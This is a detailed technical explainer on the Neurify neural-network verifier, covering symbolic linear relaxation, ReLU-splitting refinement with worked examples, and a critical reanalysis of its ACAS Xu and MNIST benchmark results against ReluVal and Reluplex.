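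Weng and colleagues proved a limit on how accurate any fast bound can be. They consider the smallest input change that alters a network's classification, measured as the sum of the changes to all the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate this change to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. SLR runs in polynomial time on a box, so on some networks its estimate must be off by at least that factor, and there a verifier has to split.

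## Directed constraint refinement: choosing and splitting the ReLUs that matter

When SLR's bounds leave a property undecided, Neurify splits a ReLU instead of halving an input's range. It uses a score to pick an overestimated ReLU that strongly influences the output, then checks the inputs that switch it off separately from those that switch it on. Each case adds a linear constraint on the inputs and makes the ReLU linear, which removes its relaxation error. Wang and colleagues call this directed constraint refinement (DCR).

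### The loop

1. Bound the network with SLR, so that every output has a lower and an upper formula in the network's inputs.
2. Ask a linear solver for an input in the region at which these formulas violate the property. If there is none, the property holds on this part.
3. If the solver returns an input, run the real network on it. If the real output also violates the property, the input is a counterexample and the search ends.
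4. Otherwise the input is a spurious counterexample. Rank the overestimated ReLUs by how strongly the output can react to them, and take the highest.
5. Let z be that ReLU's input. Create one case with the constraint z ≤ 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, and another with z > 0, where it outputs z. Go back to step 1 with each.

Neurify searches depth first, so it finishes one case of a split, including any further splits, before starting the other. This order doesn't shorten a proof, which has to cover every case, but it keeps only one waiting case per level in memory.

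For an image classifier with correct label t and rival label o, step 2 looks for an input x with

lower_t(x) − upper_o(x) < 0,

and the program repeats this for each rival. The network's inputs are the only variables in this linear program, since SLR has already expressed everything else in terms of them. Ehlers's Planet, by contrast, needs variables for the ReLUs as well.

As printed, the constraint is looser than necessary. Suppose an overestimated ReLU feeds the correct label with weight 2 and the rival with weight 1. The constraint uses the ReLU's lower line for the correct label and its upper line for the rival, although the output cannot be on both lines at once. A program that subtracts the two weights first gets a weight of 1 and needs only the lower line.

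The solver also gives Neurify a better way to look for counterexamples. ReluVal tests the midpoint of each box, while Neurify tests an input at which the approximation already violates the property. Wang and colleagues report that, on 60 MNIST properties Neurify had shown to be violated, the Carlini-Wagner attack found counterexamples for 47% from 20 random starting points and 43% from five. This comparison favours Neurify because it leaves out any violation that only the attack could find.

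### One split finishes the running example

For f = ReLU(2x + y) + ReLU(−x − 2y) on the square, SLR gave the upper formula 0.5x − 0.5y + 3. This formula exceeds the limit of 3.5 wherever x − y > 1, and a solver that looks for the largest violation returns the corner (1, −1), where the formula gives 4. In the real network both ReLUs receive 1 at that corner, so f is only 2 and the counterexample is spurious. Splitting on z1 = 2x + y gives:

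| Case | Upper formula for f | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5x − 0.5y + 3 | 4 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | −0.5x − y + 1.5 | 3 |
| z1 > 0 | 1.5x + 1.5 | 3 |

When z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so only the second ReLU's upper line remains. When z1 > 0, the exact formula 2x + y replaces the first ReLU's upper line. Both cases give an upper bound of 3, so one split proves the property. The bounds are exact because f reaches 3 at (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

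Input bisection with SLR also needed only one split here, with bounds of 3.1 and 3. Halving one of two inputs considerably narrows the ranges of both ReLUs. *BernBRS* (2026) estimates how this effect changes with the number of inputs, for networks with polynomial activation functions. Halving one neuron's range removes about three quarters of that neuron's share of the error, while halving one of d equally important inputs reduces the error at every neuron, but only by about 1/d.

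If N neurons contribute equally to the error, halving an input therefore removes about N/d neurons' worth of error, while splitting a neuron removes 3/4 of one neuron's. ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, so N/d is 60 and halving an input is much better. The smallest MNIST network in the Neurify experiments has 48 ReLUs and 784 inputs, so N/d is about 0.06 and splitting a neuron is better. Splitting a ReLU removes all of its error, so the constants are different, but the dependence on d is similar.

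### From input scores to neuron scores

ReluVal's backward pass, which Wang and colleagues designed to score the inputs, already computed most of what Neurify needs to rank its ReLUs. It starts from the output weights, multiplies by each ReLU's range of slopes and by the weights between layers, and adds up the paths.

Suppose ReLU a feeds ReLU b with weight 3 and ReLU c with weight −2, and b and c each feed the output with weight 1. If b is always on and c is overestimated, the output's gradient with respect to a's output lies in

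3 · [1, 1] − 2 · [0, 1] = [1, 3].

If a is also overestimated, multiplying by its slope range gives [0, 3] as the gradient with respect to its input. The score of a is then 3, the largest absolute value in the interval.

ReluVal computes gradient intervals backward through the network to the input features and uses only the intervals for those features. The same pass produces an interval for every hidden neuron, and Neurify uses these to score the ReLUs. Scoring all the ReLUs therefore takes no more work than scoring the inputs. In the running example, the gradient lies in [0, 1] for both z1 and z2, so the scores tie and either ReLU could be split first.

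The Neurify paper mentions only the gradient, but Liu and colleagues' version of the algorithm multiplies it by the width of the neuron's range, just as ReluVal's smear score multiplied the gradient by the width of the feature's range. The paper also doesn't specify which output's gradient to use. Liu and colleagues use the gradient of the constraint that the solver found most violated. For a classifier, this constraint involves the rival label that comes closest to overtaking the correct one, or overtakes it by the most, in the approximation.

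### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient measures how much a ReLU influences the output, but splitting a ReLU removes only its relaxation error, which may be small. For example, a ReLU with gradient 10 and input range [−0.1, 3] has a maximum relaxation error, −ul/(u − l), of about 0.097, while one with gradient 1 and range [−3, 3] has a maximum of 1.5. After multiplying by the gradients, the first ReLU can add at most 0.97 to the output error and the second 1.5. Ranking by gradient still puts the first ahead, 10 to 1, and so does ranking by gradient times input width, 31 to 6.

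The largest error can also be misleading, because the error at the solver's point may be much smaller. Take g = ReLU(2x + y) − ReLU(−x − 2y), for which SLR's upper bound was 4.5 and the true maximum 3. Both ReLUs have the same gradient in absolute value, the same range and the same largest error, so all the scores so far tie. But only one choice works:

| ReLU split | Upper bound when its input ≤ 0 | Upper bound when its input > 0 |
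|---|---|---|
| z1 = 2x + y | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| z2 = −x − 2y | 3 | 2.25 |

Splitting z2 proves g ≤ 3.5 at once, while splitting z1 leaves the bound at 4.5 in one of the two cases. The spurious counterexample is the corner (1, 1), where z1 is 3 and z2 is −3. The upper line for z1 is exact there, but the lower line for z2 gives −1.5 where the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole excess of 1.5 comes from z2. Scoring each ReLU by the gap between its line and its real output at the solver's point would have selected z2, and the program has all the numbers needed to do this after step 3.

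Some evidence suggests that better scores make little difference in practice. Henriksen (2019), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, built the verifier VeriNet on Neurify's approach but replaced the gradient with a score based on how much relaxation error each ReLU passes on to the output. He did not see a very significant difference in performance between the two scores.

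Both scores also leave out side effects. Splitting an early ReLU tightens the ranges of the ReLUs after it, so the split is more useful than its score indicates. Splitting a late ReLU takes less computation, because the program recomputes the formulas only from that layer onwards. Henriksen thought these two omissions might partly cancel. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio later added the effect on subsequent ReLUs to the score.

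The score may also have less effect on splitting in the released program than the paper suggests. Henriksen, who modified Neurify's source code for his own experiments, says the program splits layer by layer, starting at the first fully connected layer and moving on only after splitting all the ReLUs there. Brix and Noll say it splits the ReLUs with the highest output gradient first. Both descriptions can be right if the gradient decides the order within each layer, but neither Henriksen nor Brix and Noll mention multiplying the gradient by the width.

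Henriksen objects to this order because a network may have thousands of ReLUs in its early layers and only a hundred in a later one. The program may then split many unimportant ReLUs before it reaches the influential ones.

### At most 2^n cases

If n ReLUs are overestimated at the start, their modes have at most 2^n combinations. Once Neurify has split all n, each remaining case is linear, so SLR needs no relaxation and its formulas equal the network's real output. If the solver finds no violation in such a case, none exists, and any input it returns is a real counterexample. With exact arithmetic, the search therefore ends after at most 2^n final cases, or 2^(n+1) − 1 cases in total. This is the argument for Neurify's completeness.

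Input bisection has no comparable limit, because its bound can converge on the true maximum without ever reaching it. Consider

f = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 2.

This function rises to 1 at x = 0 and then falls, so the property f ≤ 1 holds with no margin. Halving the range leaves 0 in [−1, 0.5], then in [−0.25, 0.5], and so on. Zero always divides the interval in the ratio 1:2 or 2:1, so no cut lands on it. SLR's bound exceeds 1 by 1/3 on the original range, by 1/6 after one halving and by 1/12 after two, and the excess keeps halving without reaching zero. ReluVal's bounds never reach 1 either. Splitting the second ReLU at x = 0 proves the property in one step, since f is x + 1 on one side and 1 − x on the other.

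Exact ties like this are unlikely in trained networks, and bisection also finishes if there is any margin. In practice, the number of cases each method needs matters more than the difference between their guarantees.

The completeness argument is harder to apply in deeper layers, where a neuron's input may have different lower and upper formulas. The true input z is then not a linear formula, so a linear solver cannot take z ≤ 0 or z > 0 as a constraint. Wang and colleagues write a single formula for simplicity and do not treat this situation separately. Liu and colleagues use three cases: both formulas are at least 0, both are at most 0, or the lower is at most 0 and the upper at least 0. They write that none of these introduces over-approximation, but in the mixed case the ReLU's output can still be anywhere between 0 and the upper formula after the split.

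Splitting layer by layer avoids this problem. Every neuron in the first layer has one exact formula. Once the program has settled all the ReLUs in that layer, the second layer's inputs have exact formulas too, and so on through the later layers. Every split then follows the ReLU's true boundary, so the mixed case never occurs. This works only if the program starts at the first layer. The argument does not cover a convolutional network if the program starts at the first fully connected layer, as Henriksen's description suggests, and never splits the convolutional ReLUs before it.

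Even for the 48-ReLU MNIST network, splitting every ReLU could produce 2^48 branches, or about 280 trillion. Neurify is practical only because it can usually close a branch long before it has split every ReLU. Many ReLUs are not overestimated to begin with, and the bound may become tight enough while others are still overestimated. On 37 ACAS Xu and 60 MNIST properties that Neurify proved, Wang and colleagues found that running time grew exponentially with both the average and the maximum depth of the search tree.

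### Slanted cuts need a linear solver

After a ReLU split, the region is no longer a box, so one pass over a formula's coefficients does not give its exact maximum. The constraint 2x + y ≤ 0 cuts the square along a line from (−0.5, 1) to (0.5, −1). The smallest box around the piece below that line is [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 1], which still covers three quarters of the square. To use the cut fully, the program has to optimise over the piece itself, which requires a linear solver.

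The solver is essential for g, although the running example did not need it because the bounds of 3 hold over the whole square. When z2 > 0, the upper formula for g is 2x + 2.5y + 1.5, which reaches 6 at (1, 1), but that corner violates the constraint x + 2y < 0. With the constraint, the maximum falls to 2.25, at (1, −0.5).

Each further split adds a slanted constraint, so the linear programs grow as the search deepens. Some combinations of constraints cause long delays, so in Debona, Brix and Noll stop the solver after 30 seconds and continue with the next split. Stopping early cannot produce a false proof, because Debona treats the case as unresolved.

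Splitting layer by layer also leaves the existing constraints unchanged, because their formulas depend only on earlier layers. The program can therefore add or remove the latest constraint by itself. Henriksen gave up this advantage in VeriNet, which can split an early ReLU after a later one. The later ReLU's formula then changes, and the program has to rewrite a constraint that is already in the solver. He calls this computationally expensive, but dropping the layer order still brought some improvement on networks with layers of equal size and a large improvement on convolutional networks that narrow towards the output.

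The solver could also tighten the ranges of the other ReLUs. For example, when z1 ≤ 0, z2 ranges over [−1.5, 3] instead of [−3, 3]. Liu and colleagues' version computes every neuron's range with linear programs, which gives tighter relaxations but requires solving several programs per neuron. The Neurify paper describes solver calls only for checking the property at the output.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) splits the input region along arbitrary planes, so its slanted cuts don't have to follow a ReLU's boundary. Neurify still uses bisection for changes in an image's brightness or contrast. All the pixels change together in these cases, so the program can halve all their ranges at once, and the large number of inputs is not a problem.

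Neurify has about 26,000 lines of C code, compared with about 3,000 for ReluVal. It uses lp_solve 5.5, a free linear solver. Properties that limit the Euclidean size of a change are not linear, so for these it uses the commercial solver Gurobi. The two cases of a split are independent, so Wang and colleagues set up a pool of threads, each with its own copy of lp_solve. As in ReluVal, the program moves work between threads to keep them busy. According to Brix and Noll, it still does not always use all the available threads.

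Memory is another constraint, because every neuron's formula has a coefficient for each input. Henriksen found that memory limits both Neurify and VeriNet on large networks. The largest network in the Neurify experiments steers a self-driving car and has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. One set of formulas for its ReLUs contains about 308 million coefficients, or 1.2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

### Does rounding protect the solver's answers?

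Neurify rounds its bounds outward, as ReluVal does, which keeps the formulas valid. But lp_solve then works on them with its own floating-point arithmetic and tolerances, which Neurify's rounding does not control.

A solver error is dangerous only when the solver wrongly reports that no violating input exists, because Neurify then accepts the case as proved. If the solver wrongly returns an input, Neurify discovers the mistake by running the real network on it. Henriksen states explicitly that VeriNet's soundness proof assumes the solver is sound.

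A verifier can remove this dependence cheaply. Suppose it wants an upper bound on a formula p(x) over the part of a box where q(x) ≤ 0. For any number λ ≥ 0,

max of p(x) where q(x) ≤ 0 ≤ max of p(x) − λ · q(x) over the whole box,

because subtracting λ · q(x) can only raise the value wherever q(x) ≤ 0. The right-hand side is a linear formula on a box, so the program can compute it in one pass with outward rounding. The solver only has to suggest λ, and a poor suggestion makes the bound looser without making it false. For g, p is 2x + 2.5y + 1.5 and q is x + 2y. With λ = 1.25 the formula becomes 0.75x + 1.5, which gives the exact bound of 2.25. With λ = 1 the bound is 3, still enough to prove g ≤ 3.5.

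Wang and colleagues describe no such check, so Neurify's proofs depend on lp_solve being right whenever it reports that no violation exists. Brix and Noll later found false proofs, which they attributed to bugs in Neurify's own code.

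## The ACAS Xu timings: how much faster was Neurify?

To measure the effect of SLR and DCR together, Wang and colleagues timed Neurify on the same 15 ACAS Xu properties on which they had compared ReluVal with Reluplex. They number these φ1 to φ15 and report that Neurify is on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal, but the ratios in their table run from 0.8 to 45:

| Property | Networks | ReluVal (seconds) | Neurify (seconds) | ReluVal ÷ Neurify | Reluplex ÷ Neurify |
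|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 14,603 | 458.75 | 31.8 | > 966 |
| φ2 | 34 | 117,243 | 16,491.83 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| φ3 | 42 | 19,019 | 600.64 | 31.7 | 58 |
| φ4 | 42 | 442 | 54.56 | 8.1 | 255 |
| φ5 | 1 | 217 | 21.38 | 10.1 | 1,086 |
| φ6 | 1 | 46.6 | 1.48 | 31.5 | 148,872 |
| φ7 | 1 | 9,240 | 563.55 | 16.4 | > 153 |
| φ8 | 1 | 40.4 | 33.17 | 1.2 | 1,302 |
| φ9 | 1 | 15,640 | 921.06 | 17.0 | 126 |
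| φ10 | 1 | 10.9 | 1.16 | 9.4 | 20,416 |
| φ11 | 1 | 27.9 | 0.62 | 45.0 | 7,089 |
| φ12 | 1 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 19,664 |
| φ13 | 1 | 148 | 38.11 | 3.9 | > 4,534 |
| φ14 | 2 | 289 | 22.87 | 12.6 | > 7,556 |
| φ15 | 2 | 877 | 91.71 | 9.6 | 342 |

The network counts come from the ReluVal paper, and each property's time is the total over all its networks. A ">" marks a property on which Reluplex ran out of time. Neurify proved 141 cases safe and found violations in 37, with no timeouts under a one-hour limit. ReluVal had already settled all 15 properties, so Neurify's only improvement on this benchmark was speed.

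Neurify was slower than ReluVal on one property, φ12, by 26 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues give a single time per property and don't report how much it varies between runs, so a gap this small could come from start-up time alone. On φ8 the two programs took nearly the same time. On the other 13 properties Neurify was at least 3.9 times as fast as ReluVal, a difference too consistent to be noise.

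### The same box, very different speedups

Comparing properties that share an input box gives some idea of where the speedup comes from. φ1, φ2 and φ12 all cover a distant intruder that is much slower than one's own aircraft and approaches from any angle. φ1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, φ2 requires that this score is never the highest of the five, and φ12 requires that it is always the lowest. The speedup is 31.8 for φ1, 7.1 for φ2 and 0.8 for φ12. Neurify needed about 10 seconds per network for φ1 and about 485 for φ2, so the size of the input region explains little of the difficulty.

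Some of the difference probably comes from violated properties. Tighter bounds help throughout a proof, but the time to refute a property depends partly on how early the search happens to reach a counterexample. Most of the networks violate φ2, so that row largely measures how long it takes to find counterexamples.

φ5 and φ11 use the same network as well as the same box. φ5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, which means beating all four rival advisories, while φ11 requires it only to beat "clear of conflict". ReluVal's time falls by a factor of about 8 from the harder property to the easier one, and Neurify's falls by a factor of about 34. The speedup is 10 for φ5 and 45, the largest in the table, for φ11. A plausible explanation is that Neurify's tighter bound settled most of φ11 with very few splits, whereas φ5 still needed many.

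### Where does the figure of 20 come from?

Wang and colleagues do not explain how they averaged, and the usual methods do not give 20:

| Average | ReluVal ÷ Neurify | Reluplex ÷ Neurify (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 ratios | 15.7 | 14,160 |
| Median | 10.1 | 1,086 |
| Geometric mean | 10.0 | 1,200 |
| Ratio of total times | 9.2 | 78 |
| Ratio of total times without φ2 | 21.6 | 495 |
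| Mean weighted by number of networks | 20.0 | 1,570 |

The weighted mean counts each property's ratio once for every network it covers, so φ1 counts 45 times and φ5 once. It matches the published figure and may well be its source, but neither paper describes such a calculation. With this weighting, φ1 and φ3, which both have ratios above 31, make up almost half of the 176 entries. The calculation also uses a property's overall ratio for each network it covers, because Wang and colleagues do not publish times for individual networks.

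The whole benchmark would have taken about 49 hours with ReluVal and a little over 5 with Neurify. The ratio of these totals depends heavily on φ2, which takes 85% of Neurify's total time and 66% of ReluVal's. Without φ2, the ratio more than doubles, to 21.6, which could also be where the 20 comes from.

For the typical property, the geometric mean is a better guide than the ordinary mean because it gives the same speedup whichever program's time is the numerator. The ordinary mean of Neurify's time as a share of ReluVal's is 21%, which would make Neurify only 4.7 times as fast. The geometric mean speedup is 10 and the median is about the same, so a factor of about 10 is a fairer summary than 20.

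The two tools' times for φ2 may not cover the same networks. The network counts in the ReluVal paper add up to 176, but Neurify's 141 safe and 37 violated cases add up to 178. The two extra cases are probably the two networks that Wang and colleagues left out of the earlier comparison on φ2. If Neurify's time for φ2 includes both, it covers 36 networks while ReluVal's covers 34, and the printed ratio is too low.

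Neurify never reached the one-hour limit, so the two networks took it at most 7,200 seconds in total and the other 34 took at least 9,292 seconds. The speedup on φ2 could therefore rise from 7.1 to at most 12.6, and the ratio of totals from 9.2 to at most 14.7, both still below 20.

### 5,000 times faster than Reluplex

The comparison with Reluplex is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe Neurify as 5,000 times faster than Reluplex "on average" in their introduction, but "up to 5,000×" faster in their evaluation. Their poster gives the number with neither qualification.

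"Up to" is wrong by the paper's own table, where five properties have ratios above 5,000. The largest is 148,872, for φ6, which took Reluplex 61 hours and Neurify a second and a half. "On average" is also wrong. The mean of the ratios is at least 14,160, and φ6 alone accounts for 70% of the sum. Without φ6, the mean is about 4,540, the closest any of these calculations comes to 5,000, but the only reason to exclude it is that it is large. The weighting by networks that reproduces the figure of 20 gives only about 1,570 here.

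All the averages against Reluplex are lower bounds, since its true times on φ1, φ7, φ13 and φ14 are unknown. φ8 may belong on that list too. Reluplex's time for it is 43,200.01 seconds, almost exactly twelve hours, which looks more like a time limit than a finished run, although neither paper marks it as one. (The table also has a small slip in the φ2 row, where it prints "> 8" for a ratio of 7.5.)

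By geometric mean, ReluVal was about 120 times as fast as Reluplex, and Neurify was about 10 times as fast as ReluVal, making Neurify about 1,200 times as fast as Reluplex. Most of that speedup, at least on a logarithmic scale, came from ReluVal.

φ2 is again the exception. Neurify's advantage over Reluplex there is 7.5, and Neurify ran on eight cores, while Reluplex is hard to run in parallel. If Reluplex used a single core, the two programs may have spent about the same amount of processor time on φ2. The other ratios are too large for eight cores to explain, but they too compare a parallel program with one that probably wasn't.

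### Old times, new machine?

Every ReluVal and Reluplex time in the Neurify paper matches the one in the ReluVal paper, most of them to a hundredth of a second. Two runs of a multi-threaded program would not agree this closely over hours of computation, so Wang and colleagues must have reused the old times instead of rerunning the programs.

That would not matter if both tools had run on the same machine, but the papers leave this unclear. Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on a Linux server with eight cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. For ReluVal, the abstract mentions an "8-core machine", while the implementation section describes a Linux server with 16 cores and the same amount of memory. If ReluVal's times come from 16 cores, the comparison understates Neurify's speedup, by up to a factor of two on properties with enough parts to keep all the cores busy. If they come from eight, the machines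 may have been the same. The processor model would also matter, but neither paper gives it.

The two programs differ in their code as well as their algorithms, and they were written months apart, with one timed earlier. A tenfold difference in their speed therefore doesn't directly measure the difference between the two methods. Both programs do use the OpenBLAS library for matrix multiplication, which Wang and colleagues found to be a major factor in the speed of bounding, so the most time-consuming step at least relies on the same library.

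### SLR, DCR or both?

No ablation separates the effects of SLR and DCR on ACAS Xu. Wang and colleagues measured the two separately only on MNIST networks, which have far more inputs, and their relative contributions could easily be different on ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu speedup also includes the effect of changing how the program looks for counterexamples, and that change may matter on the 37 violated cases.

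SLR could in principle account for the whole factor of 10. Each level of splitting can double the number of parts, so a little over three levels can multiply it by 10. If SLR closed branches three or four levels earlier than concretisation did, and took about as long per part, a program that still halved its inputs would run about 10 times faster without any ReLU splitting. ReluVal's ablation had already shown that running times on ACAS Xu depend strongly on how good the bounds are.

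Wang and colleagues seem to agree with this explanation. When discussing the ACAS Xu results, they attribute ReluVal's remaining slowness to concretisation and credit the speedup to SLR, without mentioning DCR. They introduced DCR to address the difficulty of bisecting many inputs, which barely arises in ACAS Xu.

An appendix to the Neurify paper suggests that Neurify split ReLUs in at least 37 ACAS Xu cases. Wang and colleagues plot the running time of these cases against the depth of the search tree, which they describe as the tree that DCR produces. Taken literally, this description conflicts with the otherwise natural conclusion that the ACAS Xu runs kept input bisection and changed only the bound.

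The plot's caption may have "safe" where it should have "violated". It describes all the cases, 37 from ACAS Xu and 60 from MNIST, as proved safe. But Neurify found violations in exactly 37 ACAS Xu cases, and the paper's next figure covers 60 violated MNIST properties. If the caption is wrong, the exponential growth of running time with depth describes searches for counterexamples, not proofs, and the plot has no data on how Neurify handled the 141 safe cases.

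Later descriptions of Neurify suggest that it probably split ReLUs in the ACAS Xu runs, but the published accounts do not establish this. Kern and colleagues describe Neurify as solving a linear program whose constraints fix the states of certain ReLUs, and contrast this with input splitting, which produces no such constraints. Henriksen also describes Neurify as splitting ReLUs, as do Brix and Noll. But these accounts describe how Neurify works in general. It can also bisect inputs, as it does for changes in brightness, and might have used different settings for a network with five inputs.

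The timings matter because ReLU splitting may be a worse choice than input bisection on networks as small as those for ACAS Xu. *PREMAP* (2024) presents a method for approximating the set of inputs that lead to a given output, and directly compares the two kinds of split on control tasks with few inputs. Both reached the required precision, but input splitting generally needed fewer iterations, because halving the range of one input can settle several uncertain ReLUs at once, while a ReLU split settles one. The same effect should favour bisection on ACAS Xu, although *PREMAP* tested different networks on a different task, and its input splitting chose which input to split by trying the candidates, which gave better splits but sometimes took longer.

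Input splitting works on ACAS Xu with bounds close to Neurify's. Kern and colleagues tested a simplified version of their verifier that splits only inputs. It relaxes the lower and upper formulas separately, as Neurify's paper recommends, but uses CROWN's rule for the lower line. On a single thread, it settled 169 of 180 ACAS Xu tasks within a minute each. They did not test the same bounds with ReLU splits, so the result does not show whether splitting inputs or ReLUs is faster.

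If Neurify bisected inputs on ACAS Xu, then SLR produced most of the tenfold gain and the timings provide no evidence about ReLU splitting. If it split ReLUs, the gain came from SLR and ReLU splitting together, and SLR with input bisection might have done as well or better.

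## The MNIST experiments: separating the tighter bounds from the new splits

Wang and colleagues give no speedup factor for MNIST. They present the factors of 20 and 5,000 in their introduction without naming a benchmark, but on their poster they attribute both to ACAS Xu. On MNIST they count how many cases each program decides, by proof or by counterexample, within a time limit. A ratio of running times would be hard to give because ReluVal times out on most of the harder cases, so its full running time on them is unknown. They also write that SLR shortens proofs "by several orders of magnitude", but they don't time any program with and without it in their experiments.

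The MNIST counts matter more than the ACAS Xu timings for judging ReLU splitting. The timings alone don't show whether Neurify split ReLUs or inputs on ACAS Xu, but Henriksen, who worked with the source code, writes that the implementation used for those experiments still split inputs and was very similar to ReluVal's algorithm. General descriptions of Neurify suggest ReLU splits, but Henriksen's account is stronger evidence because it is specifically about the ACAS Xu runs. The roughly tenfold gain on ACAS Xu therefore came mostly from SLR, with some unknown contribution from differences in the code, and the benefit of ReLU splitting has to be judged on networks with many inputs.

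### Four networks

Three of the four MNIST networks are fully connected. They have 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, split evenly between two hidden layers, and classify 96.59%, 97.43% and 98.27% of images correctly, respectively. The fourth is convolutional, so its first two layers slide small filters over the image instead of connecting every neuron to every pixel. These layers contain 4,704 of its 4,804 ReLUs, and a fully connected layer contains the other 100.

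The property in every experiment is robustness to changes of up to ε per pixel. According to Henriksen, Neurify takes the network's own prediction on the unchanged image as the correct label, so a misclassified image does not automatically count as a violation.

With an hour per case and 100 images for each ε, Wang and colleagues report these results for the fully connected networks, as cases proved / refuted / undecided:

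| ε | 48 ReLUs | 100 ReLUs | 1,024 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 96 / 0 / 4 |
| 2 | 73 / 27 / 0 | 89 / 11 / 0 | 87 / 4 / 9 |
| 5 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 68 / 26 / 6 | 79 / 8 / 13 |
| 10 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 9 / 74 / 17 | 33 / 6 / 61 |
| 15 | 4 / 96 / 0 | 5 / 83 / 12 | 27 / 23 / 50 |

Neurify decided every case on the smallest network. On the other two, the number of decided cases falls as ε grows, then rises in the last step, from 83 to 88 on one network and from 39 to 50 on the other. One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues called a similar rise in one of its graphs counter-intuitive, and the published version explains it. When ε is small, most properties hold by a wide margin, so even a loose bound proves them. When ε is large, most properties fail, and the violations take up enough of the box that the solver's candidate inputs are often real counterexamples. The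 hard cases occur at intermediate values of ε, where a property holds narrowly or fails only in a small part of the box.

A count of decided cases combines proofs of safety with counterexamples. At ε = 15 on the 48-ReLU network, 96 of the 100 decided cases are counterexamples, which provide very little evidence of how tight Neurify's bounds are.

For the largest network, the number of refuted cases drops from 8 at ε = 5 to 6 at ε = 10, which is odd because every counterexample in the smaller box also lies in the larger one. If the images were the same, Neurify missed at least two violations at ε = 10 that it had found at ε = 5. This can happen because the solver optimises over a looser approximation in the larger box and may keep returning spurious inputs. If each ε had its own random images, the drop may be chance. The 33 and 27 proofs at the two largest values of ε also need some caution,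 since Henriksen later ran Neurify on about 50 images at each value and obtained no proofs.

### ReluVal, ReluVal with SLR, and Neurify

Wang and colleagues first compared Neurify with ReluVal and Reluplex on the three fully connected networks, using 50 random images per property and a limit of 1,200 seconds. Neurify decided the most cases throughout. The share decided by the other two programs fell quickly as ε grew, and ReluVal always timed out once ε reached 5. In the one-hour tests above, Neurify still decided between 87 and 100 of 100 cases at ε = 5.

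This comparison shows that Neurify copes with many inputs much better than ReluVal, but it doesn't show why. For that, Wang and colleagues built SLR into ReluVal and ran three programs on the same three networks, with 100 random images, ε from 1 to 10 and 600 seconds per case. The design covers three of the four possible combinations:

| | Concretisation | SLR |
|---|---|---|
| Input bisection | ReluVal | ReluVal + SLR |
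| ReLU splitting | not tested | Neurify |

Comparing ReluVal with ReluVal + SLR is the paper's cleanest test of the tighter bounds, because the program and its splits stay the same. SLR let ReluVal decide 15% more cases on average. This probably means 15 more cases per 100 images, not 15% more than ReluVal decided alone, because Wang and colleagues calculate a similar percentage that way in their test on the convolutional network.

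The tighter bound made the program about ten times as fast on ACAS Xu, but on MNIST it gained only 15 cases in 100. A tenfold speedup saves only a little over three levels of splitting. Three levels can be a good part of the tree's depth on ACAS Xu, but a program that bisects MNIST pixels may have hundreds of levels to go, and saving three rarely lets it finish. So ReluVal + SLR still timed out on most cases when ε was large.

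For the second step, Wang and colleagues write that Neurify can verify "up to 65% more cases on average compared to ReluVal". The phrase is ambiguous because it combines a maximum with an average. They plot the results separately for each network, so the 65% is most likely the largest of three per-network averages, each taken over the values of ε.

It is also unclear whether Neurify's average lead of 65 cases in 100 is over the original ReluVal or over ReluVal + SLR, though the arithmetic suggests the original. If ReluVal decides nothing from ε = 5 upwards, and the test covers the ten whole numbers from 1 to 10, it decides at most 40 cases in 100 on average. Neurify decided every case on the 48-ReLU network within an hour, so if it did nearly as well in 600 seconds, its lead over the original ReluVal there would be at least about 60, which is consistent with 65. If 65 were instead the lead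 over ReluVal + SLR, and SLR had added its usual 15, the original could have decided only about 20 in 100. That is possible but seems low, given that ReluVal had earlier proved 96% of images robust at ε = 1 and 72% at ε = 2 on a network with 1,024 ReLUs.

On the first reading, if SLR contributed 15 of the 65, the change from bisection to DCR contributed the other 50. On the second, DCR contributed all 65. Either way, the new splits contributed several times as much as the tighter bounds on at least one network. But the 15 is an average over all the networks and the 65 is from the best result, so the difference could be much smaller on other networks.

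The second step changes both the splits and the inputs that the program tests as possible counterexamples. On the 48-ReLU network, two thirds of the properties are violated at ε = 10, so part of the gain must come from finding counterexamples. Better test inputs may have helped as much as better splits. Neurify is also a separate and much larger program.

The experiment did not test the fourth combination, ReLU splits without SLR. It therefore measures the value of SLR only alongside input bisection, which works poorly with 784 inputs. SLR may add far more than 15 cases when the program splits ReLUs. Without SLR, the program would recover the exact formula for each ReLU it settles but keep discarding the formulas of all the others, so it might need to settle most of the ReLUs before a bound became useful.

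### How much narrower are the output ranges?

Wang and colleagues also measured SLR without any splitting, by comparing the average width of the output ranges with those from "naive interval arithmetic". They used 100 images and ε values of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 25:

| Network | Interval arithmetic | SLR | Improvement as printed | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs | 111.87 | 52.22 | 114.23% | 53.3% |
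| 100 ReLUs | 230.27 | 101.72 | 126.38% | 55.8% |
| 1,024 ReLUs | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 103.63% | 50.9% |

The last two columns express the same change in different ways. The printed improvement is the difference in width divided by the new width, so narrowing the range from 111.87 to 52.22 counts as a 114% improvement. Relative to the old width, the range became 53% narrower. An improvement of more than 100% means that the range shrank to less than half its old width.

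Neither column matches the 59.64% that Wang and colleagues quote elsewhere for SLR and Liu and colleagues repeat in their survey. That figure refers to overestimation error, the part of the width that exceeds the true range. Subtracting the true width from both widths makes the relative reduction larger. If the true width on the 48-ReLU network were 12, for example, the error would fall from 99.87 to 40.22, about 60%. The two results are therefore compatible, but Wang and colleagues do not report the true widths or explain how they calculated the 59.64%.

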